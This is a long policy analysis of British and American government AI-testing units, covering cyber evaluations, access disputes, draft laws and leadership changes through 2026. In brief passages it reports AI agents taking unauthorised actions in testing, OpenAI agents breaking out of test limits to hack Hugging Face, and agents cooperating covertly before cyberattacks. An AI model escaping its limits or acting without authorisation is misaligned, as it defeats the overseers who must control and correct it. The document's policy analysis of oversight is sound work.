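President Trump opened a second route on 2 June 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber-defence agency, CISA, 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The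 law firm Skadden's briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary but could become the basis for stronger federal oversight.

A May draft would have allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). At the UK institute's usual pace, 14 days are enough only for the automated tests, while 90 would usually be enough for every stage. In 30 days, testers can follow up a worrying automated result but can hardly finish expert red-teaming. By cutting the period from 90 days to 30, the government considerably reduced the amount of testing that could be completed.

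The order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, as Budd (2026), a Republican senator, noted in a letter to the White House. NIST, which hosts the center, has only a consulting role.

Outsiders know little about how the scheme works in practice. The White House announced its evaluation framework in August but did not publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). Organisations on the left and right asked for its release (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages in September, which revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Nobody outside the government and the companies can tell how many models have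 gone through the framework, or how many of the 30 days the testers got.

### What the tests measured

The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024 mainly showed that two governments could run a test together. Claude solved one fewer of the public cybersecurity challenges than the best comparison model. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the test could not rank the two models.

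On 30 September 2025 the US center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, using at least six sets of tasks in cybersecurity, software and science. Budd wrote that the center's research had exposed significant security vulnerabilities in the models and so helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Two months earlier, the administration's AI Action Plan had directed the center to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. In April 2026 the center tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the best publicly released American models (CAISI (2026)).

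The UK institute's best-known test is of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at finding unknown software flaws. In April 2026 the institute had the model attack *The Last Ones*, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

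With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. This hardly affects the main finding, because one success is enough to show that a model can carry out the whole attack by itself. A more serious limit is that the institute's simulated networks have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company.

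*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute's July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The second was a set of simulated networks, including *The Last Ones*, which each model attacked ten times with up to 100 million tokens per run. For each open model, the testers looked for an earlier closed model that did about equally well and counted the months between the two releases. The table shows their results alongside the US center's.

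| Open model | Tester | Type of test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK institute | short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK institute | simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US center | cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US center | all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK institute | short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
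| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK institute | simulated networks | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US center | five subjects | – | about 8 months |

The institute's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did noticeably worse on long attacks. The two governments used different tasks, and both found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of the same closed model, which makes that result more convincing.

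The gap could still change quickly. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. It also warned that its results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

In the July test, an agent run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the Opus price, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $85,000, compared with $1 million at a flat $10 per million tokens. The newest models may cost more, but even a unit with a budget of $10 million a year can probably afford several tests of this size.

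### What each unit has published

The UK institute reported testing 16 models in its first year and more than 30 by 2026. The yearly number seems to have changed little, although the institute's technical staff roughly tripled after May 2024. The number of models tested is a poor measure of output, because a few days of automated questions count the same as weeks of simulated attacks and red-teaming. Testing one model properly also takes more work now that models can act as agents for hours.

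Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, is better evidence that the institute's work is useful to others. Two years after the institute released Inspect, the US center used it for parts of its GLM-5.2 report, including one of the two main cyber tests. This saved the center some of the work of building its own tools.

In December 2025 the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines results from many models to show how fast they are improving. According to a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*, AI systems had begun to outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and could help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had previously been beyond them. A report like this helps ministers plan several years ahead, whereas a test of a single model goes out of date within months. The institute has also published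 a large study of AI persuasion in *Science*. In August 2026 its testers caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory.

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the US center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported this, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Two people told Transformer that the center continued testing.

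The halt in publication was partial. The GLM-5.2 report came out in July, and the same month the center and the UK institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. Both models are Chinese, so the restriction may apply mainly to American ones, but the administration has not explained it. On 24 November the center released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on uplift studies, for public comment.

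Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Budd asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sent the Commerce Secretary a list of questions to answer by 1 September. He asked why the administration had removed two of the center's leaders, taken down documents about the testing agreements and blocked reports. He also asked whether the center would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda, because its latest reports on them had reportedly left that out. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

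A secret test can be as useful to a government as a published one. But when a center publishes nothing about American models, people outside government can't check its methods or tell how thoroughly it tests those models.

### The letter of 29 November

The two units differ most in how much notice their governments take of them. On 29 November 2026, the UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, sent a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. The institute published it the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

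The directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Self's *Burnham* (2026) reported that they saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

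On Monday Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He proposed four principles: people should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. The institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and AI companies.

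Official bodies rarely get such a quick response, but the letter was probably not the only cause. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the institute sent it, and a cyberattack, apparently carried out with help from AI tools, had just forced services at Britain's work and pensions department offline. He might well have announced much the same measures without the letter. The institute gave him a technical judgement from his own officials that he could cite instead of relying on the companies' word.

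The result of the Mythos test earlier in the year had also reached senior officials. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, publicly described the result in April, while the Bank of England and the Treasury were preparing to discuss the threat to banks. Here too, Anthropic's warnings about the model may have done as much as the test to draw officials' attention.

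The American center had less influence over a more drastic decision in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the company could not reliably check nationalities, it switched both models off worldwide within hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. The center seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision, which depended more on a struggle among the president's advisers.

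The letter also describes a limit of pre-deployment tests. De Zoete and Burnikell warned that clear evidence of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it was under way. A company can use a model for its own research long before preparing it for release, so testing that starts a month before launch may be too late. In July, OpenAI agents running inside the company broke out of their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. To catch such problems early, governments would need regular information about models that companies use only internally.

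### Who sets the terms

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release. Less than three months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access, the *Financial Times* reported. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models. The new model had relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners. Anthropic gave comparable American organisations access but did not publicly explain why it had excluded the UK institute.

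Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute "has no teeth" if it depends on companies to volunteer their models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may resent foreign testers. He called any British strategy that relies on the institute for more than another two years "unserious".

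The government replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the previous week, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Anthropic's refusal is a single case, and companies have their own reasons to cooperate, since the institute finds flaws that they can fix before launch. But Anthropic could refuse without giving a reason or facing a penalty. Developers can also limit a test in subtler ways, such as allowing only a few days or supplying a version that refuses too many requests.

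If the institute had waited for a law requiring companies to give it access, it would probably not have tested any unreleased model by September 2026. Instead it relied on the companies' voluntary promises, which Sunak announced in June 2023, and it was testing unreleased models by February 2024. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but two years later Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, was still urging the government to introduce them. On 4 September 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

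The EU's experience suggests that binding rules do not guarantee quick access either. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks and still had no access to Mythos 5.1. ENISA does not enforce the EU's AI Act, so its experience is weak evidence of what access a regulator could get.

The risk of delay was a good reason to start with voluntary access in 2023, when the taskforce had almost no staff and could not have used strong powers. It is a much weaker reason to rely on goodwill in 2026, because Britain now has experienced testers who could keep working under the existing arrangements while Parliament debated a legal duty to provide access.

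## Giving the unit a basis in law

A statute can give a testing unit four things: legal existence, money, hiring rights and power over companies. A unit has legal existence if only another act of the legislature can abolish it. The statute may also name a sum of money, though in the United States the unit still needs a yearly appropriation. Hiring rights exempt the unit from the ordinary civil-service rules on pay and appointments. Power over companies means that they must provide models or information and face penalties if they refuse.

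Legislatures can grant any of these without the others. For instance, American law lets NIST pay 15 experts outside the normal pay scale, although no act creates the center that shares those positions. By early December 2026, neither Britain nor the United States had passed an act that created its unit or gave it power over companies, while South Korea and the European Union both had laws in force.

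### Congress, 2024 to 2026

Senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024, and members of the House introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act that September. Both bills would have written the American institute into law as part of NIST and left cooperation with companies voluntary. Committees approved both, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate, and they lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

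The bills failed, but the institute survived the change of administration with a new name and mission, MeriTalk reported. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-led the House's AI task force, announced that he would try again to make it permanent, and other lawmakers also tried. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a Democratic bill drafted in April, opens with a section on the renamed center. A Senate bill reuses the 2024 title, and the activities it covers would again be mostly voluntary, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

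Obernolte's most ambitious attempt was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a 269-page discussion draft he released on 4 June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It offered all four things in some form. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would establish the center in law, give it $300 million over fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and let it pay experts more than the usual government limits.

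The draft would place duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each would have to publish a plan for judging whether its models pose a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also have to cover models used only inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

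The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, which safety groups attacked. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". Hardly anyone objected to the center, but its future depended on the dispute over state laws as long as both were in the same bill.

Obernolte then introduced a separate bill for the center, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on 18 June. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. In July he put the duties on companies into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

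The bill would give the center the legal protection it now lacks, but little else. It authorizes $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 and expressly denies the director any power to regulate. Companies would still choose whether to sign testing agreements. The center has no expiry date now, but the whole section would expire five years after enactment, before the last of the authorized money could be spent.

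#### The cap on experts

The bill would let the center hire up to 15 "critical technical experts" on the special terms NIST already has, without sharing them with the rest of the agency.

The cap matters more as the budget grows. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, $20 million would pay for about 57 people, and roughly a quarter of them could be on the special terms. At $100 million a year, the center could afford about 285 people, but only one in nineteen could be on those terms. The other 270 would have to accept ordinary federal pay, and a unit trying to hire that many researchers at that pay would probably leave much of its money unspent.

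Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered amendments to raise the sum to $100 million and to lift the cap, then withdrew both. He called $20 million "insufficient" but conceded that nobody yet knew the right amount, Roll Call reported. Babin, the committee's chairman, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed, but he also wanted to avoid anything that might delay the bill later. The committee sent the bill on with the $20 million figure.

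#### Where the bills stood in December

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, as the 2024 bills did.

Bills to give the center a basis in law may find more support next time. On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress should act decisively and not leave the matter to the states, because AI is central to national security. But the 2024 bills also had support from both parties, and from OpenAI, Amazon and other companies. So far, the center's bills have failed more from a lack of floor time than from a lack of support.

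### The British promise

British MPs were complaining about voluntary access well before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that in 2024 the Commons science committee found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. The committee wanted the next government to name those developers.

Labour took office that July and used the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, to promise requirements for the developers of the most powerful models. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* reports that the government, in its reply to the committee, agreed to put the institute on a statutory footing and said it would consult shortly. According to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the science ministry intended to make the companies' voluntary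 commitments binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with some legal separation from ministers. These changes would have given the institute a legal existence and some power over companies.

No bill followed. British newspapers reported in 2025 that ministers were delaying it, partly to stay close to the new Trump administration, and that they later considered combining it with rules on copyright, a much more contentious subject. Officially, the reason was that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", as the minister Feryal Clark said in an answer headed *AI Security Institute* when an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers. Under that approach, the financial regulator, for example, deals with a bank's AI system.

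Ministers still held this position in 2026. In April Narayan said the institute's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions. In May, when an MP told him in the Commons that voluntary commitments were not enough, he pointed to existing rules and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

Regulating AI at the point of use leaves a gap, though, because a model can do damage before it has any customers. No bank or hospital was using the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, so no British regulator of banks or hospitals would have had a reason to examine them.

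By the autumn, committees of both Houses wanted legislation. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for an AI bill and a single regulator. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no statutory power to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a release. It also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

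*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, called for independent evaluation to become a requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines. The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, opposed a law requiring independent tests. He argued that most frontier AI comes from the United States and China, so if Britain regulated alone it could lose access to the technology it needs to defend itself. The government prefers an international agreement, according to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026), although Burnham has kept open the option of acting at home before the talks finish.

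Reynolds's worry is reasonable. Most British organisations rent AI through subscriptions and cloud services, and a developer could launch later in Britain. Some companies have held products back from the EU for similar reasons. Yet the leading American models are on sale in the EU, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain has more leverage than he suggests. Britain also lost early access to Mythos 5.1 without having passed any law.

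### Two laws in force

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It gives the country's AI safety institute a basis in law by allowing the science ministry to run one, but it does not require a future minister to keep it. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation must assess and reduce the risks and report the results to the ministry. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

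The Korean institute opened in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the act, so it did not need the law to start. There is little public evidence that the law has since brought it more staff or earlier access to models. The fines are small and still suspended, so a foreign developer has little reason to change its behaviour.

The EU's AI Act gives much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through outside experts, and restrict their sale. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the act's computing threshold, which can happen while the model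 is still in training. British and American testers have no legal right to such early notice.

The Commission may evaluate a model when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate risks across the EU market, but these powers do not amount to routine testing before release. By early December the Commission had announced no fines for developers of general-purpose models.

The AI Office's staff grew by about a third in the year before enforcement began. The act probably helped, because an office with legal duties can argue that it needs people to carry them out. But the act did not loosen the Commission's hiring rules, so the office got more posts and still filled them slowly.

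| Law or bill | Existence | Money | Hiring rights | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | yes | $300m over three years | higher pay for experts | published risk plans, daily fines |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | yes, for five years | $20m a year | 15 experts | none |
| Senate bill of 2026 | yes | unclear | expert posts until 2035 | mostly voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | no | no | no | audits, incident reports |
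| Korea's AI Basic Act | permitted, not required | no fixed sum | none | risk reports, small fines |
| EU AI Act | office already existed | no fixed sum | none | documents, evaluations, large fines |

### How long a law takes

| Law or promise | First proposal | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 |
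| Korea's AI Basic Act | July 2020 | January 2026 | 66 |
| US bills for the center | April 2024 | – | 31 so far |
| British promise | July 2024 | – | 28 so far |

The Korean figure is the most debatable, because the early bills lapsed when the previous Assembly's term ended. The new Assembly, elected in 2024, took about 20 months from its first sitting to the law's start date. Even that is twice as long as Britain took, starting from nothing, to begin testing unreleased models.

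Governments can legislate faster in an emergency, and a short act to create a unit would be much simpler than the EU's act. But the center's bill, which is short and had unanimous support in committee, still wasn't law five months later.

### What a law secures

The usual argument for a statute is that it makes the unit harder to abolish, because repealing an act takes votes and gives defenders time to organise. That protection may also matter to researchers deciding whether to leave a company for a unit that might not exist in three years.

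Access is the better argument for a legal basis, at least in Britain. A legal duty on companies to give access would let the institute test models they would rather not share, and could cover models used only inside the company. It would also help the institute in ordinary negotiations, because a developer who knows that testers can insist on three more weeks may agree to the extra time without being forced.

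A statute can also make the unit accountable to the legislature. The House bill would require a yearly report on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps. Britain has no equivalent requirement. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. He eventually offered a date when MPs would be away.

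### What a law costs

Besides the delay, the main drawback is that the remit goes out of date. The EU's original proposal of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared during negotiations, and legislators had to add a new chapter. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks AI models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that pace held for the 39 months the EU needed, models would be completing tasks more than 200 times as long by the time a law took effect.

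Experts also disagree about what the law should cover. In *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes continuing disputes over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. An act that settled these questions in detail would get some of them wrong.

Good drafting solves part of this problem. The House bill leaves the definition of a "covered frontier system" to the center, which would have 180 days to publish one and could update it at any time. Other parts of the bill are less flexible. It names seven kinds of attack for the center to work on, and the original text did not mention AI systems that do AI research. The committee added that subject by amendment in June, and five months later it was the main worry in the British institute's letter to Burnham.

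A law could also reduce informal cooperation, since companies may volunteer less to testers whose findings can lead to a fine. No one knows yet how large this effect would be, because the EU's powers are only four months old.

The House bill addresses this fear by protecting companies' information. The information would be exempt from freedom of information requests, the center could not publish it without the company's consent, and no government body could use it to regulate the activity it concerned. These protections would reassure developers. They would also write the weakest feature of voluntary testing into law, because if a company's own data revealed a serious danger, the center could tell the White House but no agency could base a regulation of that activity on the data.

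A better compromise would keep the testers separate from the enforcers, as Australia plans to do, but let the testers pass on evidence of serious danger. The duty on companies could be just as narrow. They would have to give the testers a working version of the model for a fixed number of days and tell them about serious incidents. This duty would not depend on a settled theory of AI risk.

### The American record as a test

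The table compares the House bill with what happened to the US center in 2025 and 2026, to assess whether the bill would have helped the center if Congress had passed it in time.

| What happened | What the bill provides | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| New name and mission, June 2025 | name and duties fixed in law | would have prevented or limited it |
| White House removed the director after four days, April 2026 | no fixed term, no limit on removal | none |
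| Details of company agreements taken down, May 2026 | no duty to publish agreements | none |
| Pause in public reports, June 2026 | director "may" publish evaluations | little |
| Minor role for NIST in the June 2026 order | a seat in White House talks on AI policy | some |
| Plan to move out three senior officials, October 2026 | no protection for staff | none |
| Funding stuck at $10m | permission for $20m | depends on Congress |

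The bill protects the unit most strongly against abolition, which never happened. Most of the damage came from decisions about personnel and publication, which the bill leaves the administration as free to make as before. A director could in theory have published reports against the White House's wishes, but the administration could have replaced that director the same week.

The bill would include the center's director in any White House process on AI policy and let the center send assessments straight to the National Security Council. If the bill had already been law, the center would have had a right to be heard on the June executive order and perhaps on the order that led Anthropic to switch off its models, although nobody would have had to take its advice.

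Events at NIST are a further reason for doubt. Most of the dismissals in March 2025 were in its semiconductor offices, which were backed by a statute and tens of billions of dollars. Researchers at the AI center kept their jobs, although the center had no statute.

A bill written with this record in mind would instead give the director a fixed term, require at least a summary of every completed test within a set number of months, and set a minimum budget where the current spending agreement sets a maximum. An administration could still ignore a deadline or leave a post empty, but it would have to do so in public.

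## Surviving a change of government: renamings, removals and continuity

The UK institute and the US center both survived changes of government without a statute to protect them. In Britain, Labour defeated the Conservatives in July 2024 and replaced its own prime minister two years later. In the United States, Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

A new government can change a unit's name, remit, staff or actual work, and these often change separately. The US center kept testing models under three names, and it suffered the most damage in a year when its name stayed the same.

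### Washington, January to July 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. That order had given the US AI Safety Institute most of its assignments. The institute stayed open and still had its place inside NIST, money from Congress and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but its staff no longer had a current statement of what they were supposed to do.

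Elizabeth Kelly, the director, left on 5 February, two days short of a year in the job. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she wrote on LinkedIn that the institute's future was bright, though the administration's plans for it were unclear. Two weeks later the institute faced the threat of mass dismissals, which Fortune warned might be fatal to such a new organisation. That month the institute and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, also announced an agreement to develop new tests together.

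The administration took 134 days to decide what to do with the institute. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it six tasks. He presented this as a break with the past, saying in the Department of Commerce's statement that censorship and regulation had been passed off as national security.

Lutnick changed the language used to describe the institute more than its tasks. He left its role as developers' main contact in government almost unchanged. He also kept the voluntary agreements, the guidance for developers and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, so the testers could continue much the same work.

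The new list omits the word "safety" and content authentication, one of the institute's original subjects. Lutnick added assessments of foreign AI systems, including any hidden "backdoors", and of international AI competition. He also wanted the center to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. That task is awkward for a testing body, because a unit that argues against foreign rules for American models has a reason to hope it finds nothing wrong with them.

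Two qualifications in the list affected the center's work, or could have. The center was to lead "unclassified" evaluations, which left secret testing to others, and a year later Trump gave a classified cyber test to the Treasury and two security agencies. The center was also to focus on "demonstrable risks". It is harder to demonstrate that a future system might escape human control than to demonstrate a hacking skill on a simulated network, so a cautious manager could have taken the phrase as a reason to drop research on loss of control. Paul Christiano nevertheless kept his post, and Transformer still listed him as head of AI safety a year after the organisation had dropped "safety" from its name.

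The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center the added job of checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. It was to publish these evaluations "as appropriate", a phrase Khanna quoted in his August 2026 letter. By then the center had reportedly left the subject out of its latest reports. Under that wording, the administration could drop the subject from public reports without amending the plan.

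Meanwhile, Smith (2026) reported in March 2026 that the center was looking for AI experts as its work under the plan expanded. In May the center announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to Fortune (2026). It had finished one pre-deployment test by November 2024, so it probably did most of the 40 after Trump took office. Even if many of them were brief, the total shows that testing continued after the renaming.

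### Burns, Fall and an acting head

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. He lost the job within days, and there are two accounts of how.

The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign. According to MeriTalk's summary of the story, he had been director for four days, and the request came after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use the company's models without restrictions.

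The Commerce Department's version is milder. The department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still in "onboarding", according to the Daily Signal article *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal corrected the article, which had originally said Burns would leave the center.

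The accounts differ over who made the decision and whether Burns had started. They don't contradict each other on the motive, because the department didn't give one. That makes the Post's account more convincing, since a department rarely replaces a director it has just picked in his first week unless somebody has objected. In August, Khanna was still asking for the justification.

Either version is bad for recruitment. Burns had never hidden where he used to work. Any researcher thinking of leaving an AI company for the center now has to consider whether they could lose the new job as well if that company quarrels with the government.

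Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* lists Fall's earlier posts, which include director of the Energy Department's Office of Science and acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. None of them was in frontier AI, but he knew how to run government science, which is useful in a unit that has to buy computing and defend a budget. His resignation became public on 20 July.

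A Commerce official then told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. In April the department's spokesman had called Fall "the next Director" without mentioning a time limit. Either the plan changed or the department had not disclosed the limit. If other officials knew the appointment was temporary, the director would have had trouble winning arguments in Washington.

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the center's acting director. He had been sworn in as director of NIST on 30 June, so within three weeks he was running both a large agency and its most politically exposed unit. The department expected to name a permanent director for the center within weeks, but the center still didn't have one on 8 November, 111 days later.

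Testers can do a lot of work under an acting head, but someone also has to negotiate with companies and bring results to senior officials. The timing was bad for that because, according to Johnson, Fall left just as the White House was making the center one of its main ways of judging which new models were a step change in capability.

### "Super intelligence" and the White House

The second renaming came from Trump's complaints about the word "artificial" and had almost nothing to do with the center. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) dates those complaints back to July 2025. On 19 September 2026, Trump opened an online poll on alternatives such as "Extreme Intelligence". Three days later he announced "Super Intelligence" in a speech to the United Nations, and on 29 September he signed an order requiring the whole executive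 branch to use it. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

NIST's description of the renamed center opens with the same sentence as Lutnick's June 2025 list, except with "SI" in place of "AI". The work has also continued. Under the center's new name, NIST has published practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, and it is taking comments on draft guidance about uplift studies until 22 February 2027.

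The clearest example of continuity is DualChem, a chemistry test that spans all three of the institute's names. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of the agreement that Scale and the institute had announced in the month Kelly left. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

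The test took 20 months from announcement to publication, which is slow. But Scale's staff had no reason to stop when the center's directors changed. A unit that expects political trouble could protect some of its work by sharing it with an outside partner, provided the partner isn't one of the companies being tested.

The new name could easily mislead readers. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but guidance on "SI-driven uplift" applies to models people already use. Someone who searches federal documents for "artificial intelligence" may also miss the newest ones. Both problems are minor, and a careful reader can get around them.

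The change in who supervises the center could matter much more. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to the president's decisions on AI.

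The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News on 8 November, cited two former government officials, who asked not to be named, as saying that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports are consistent, although the first describes a planned move of three people and the second a looser arrangement.

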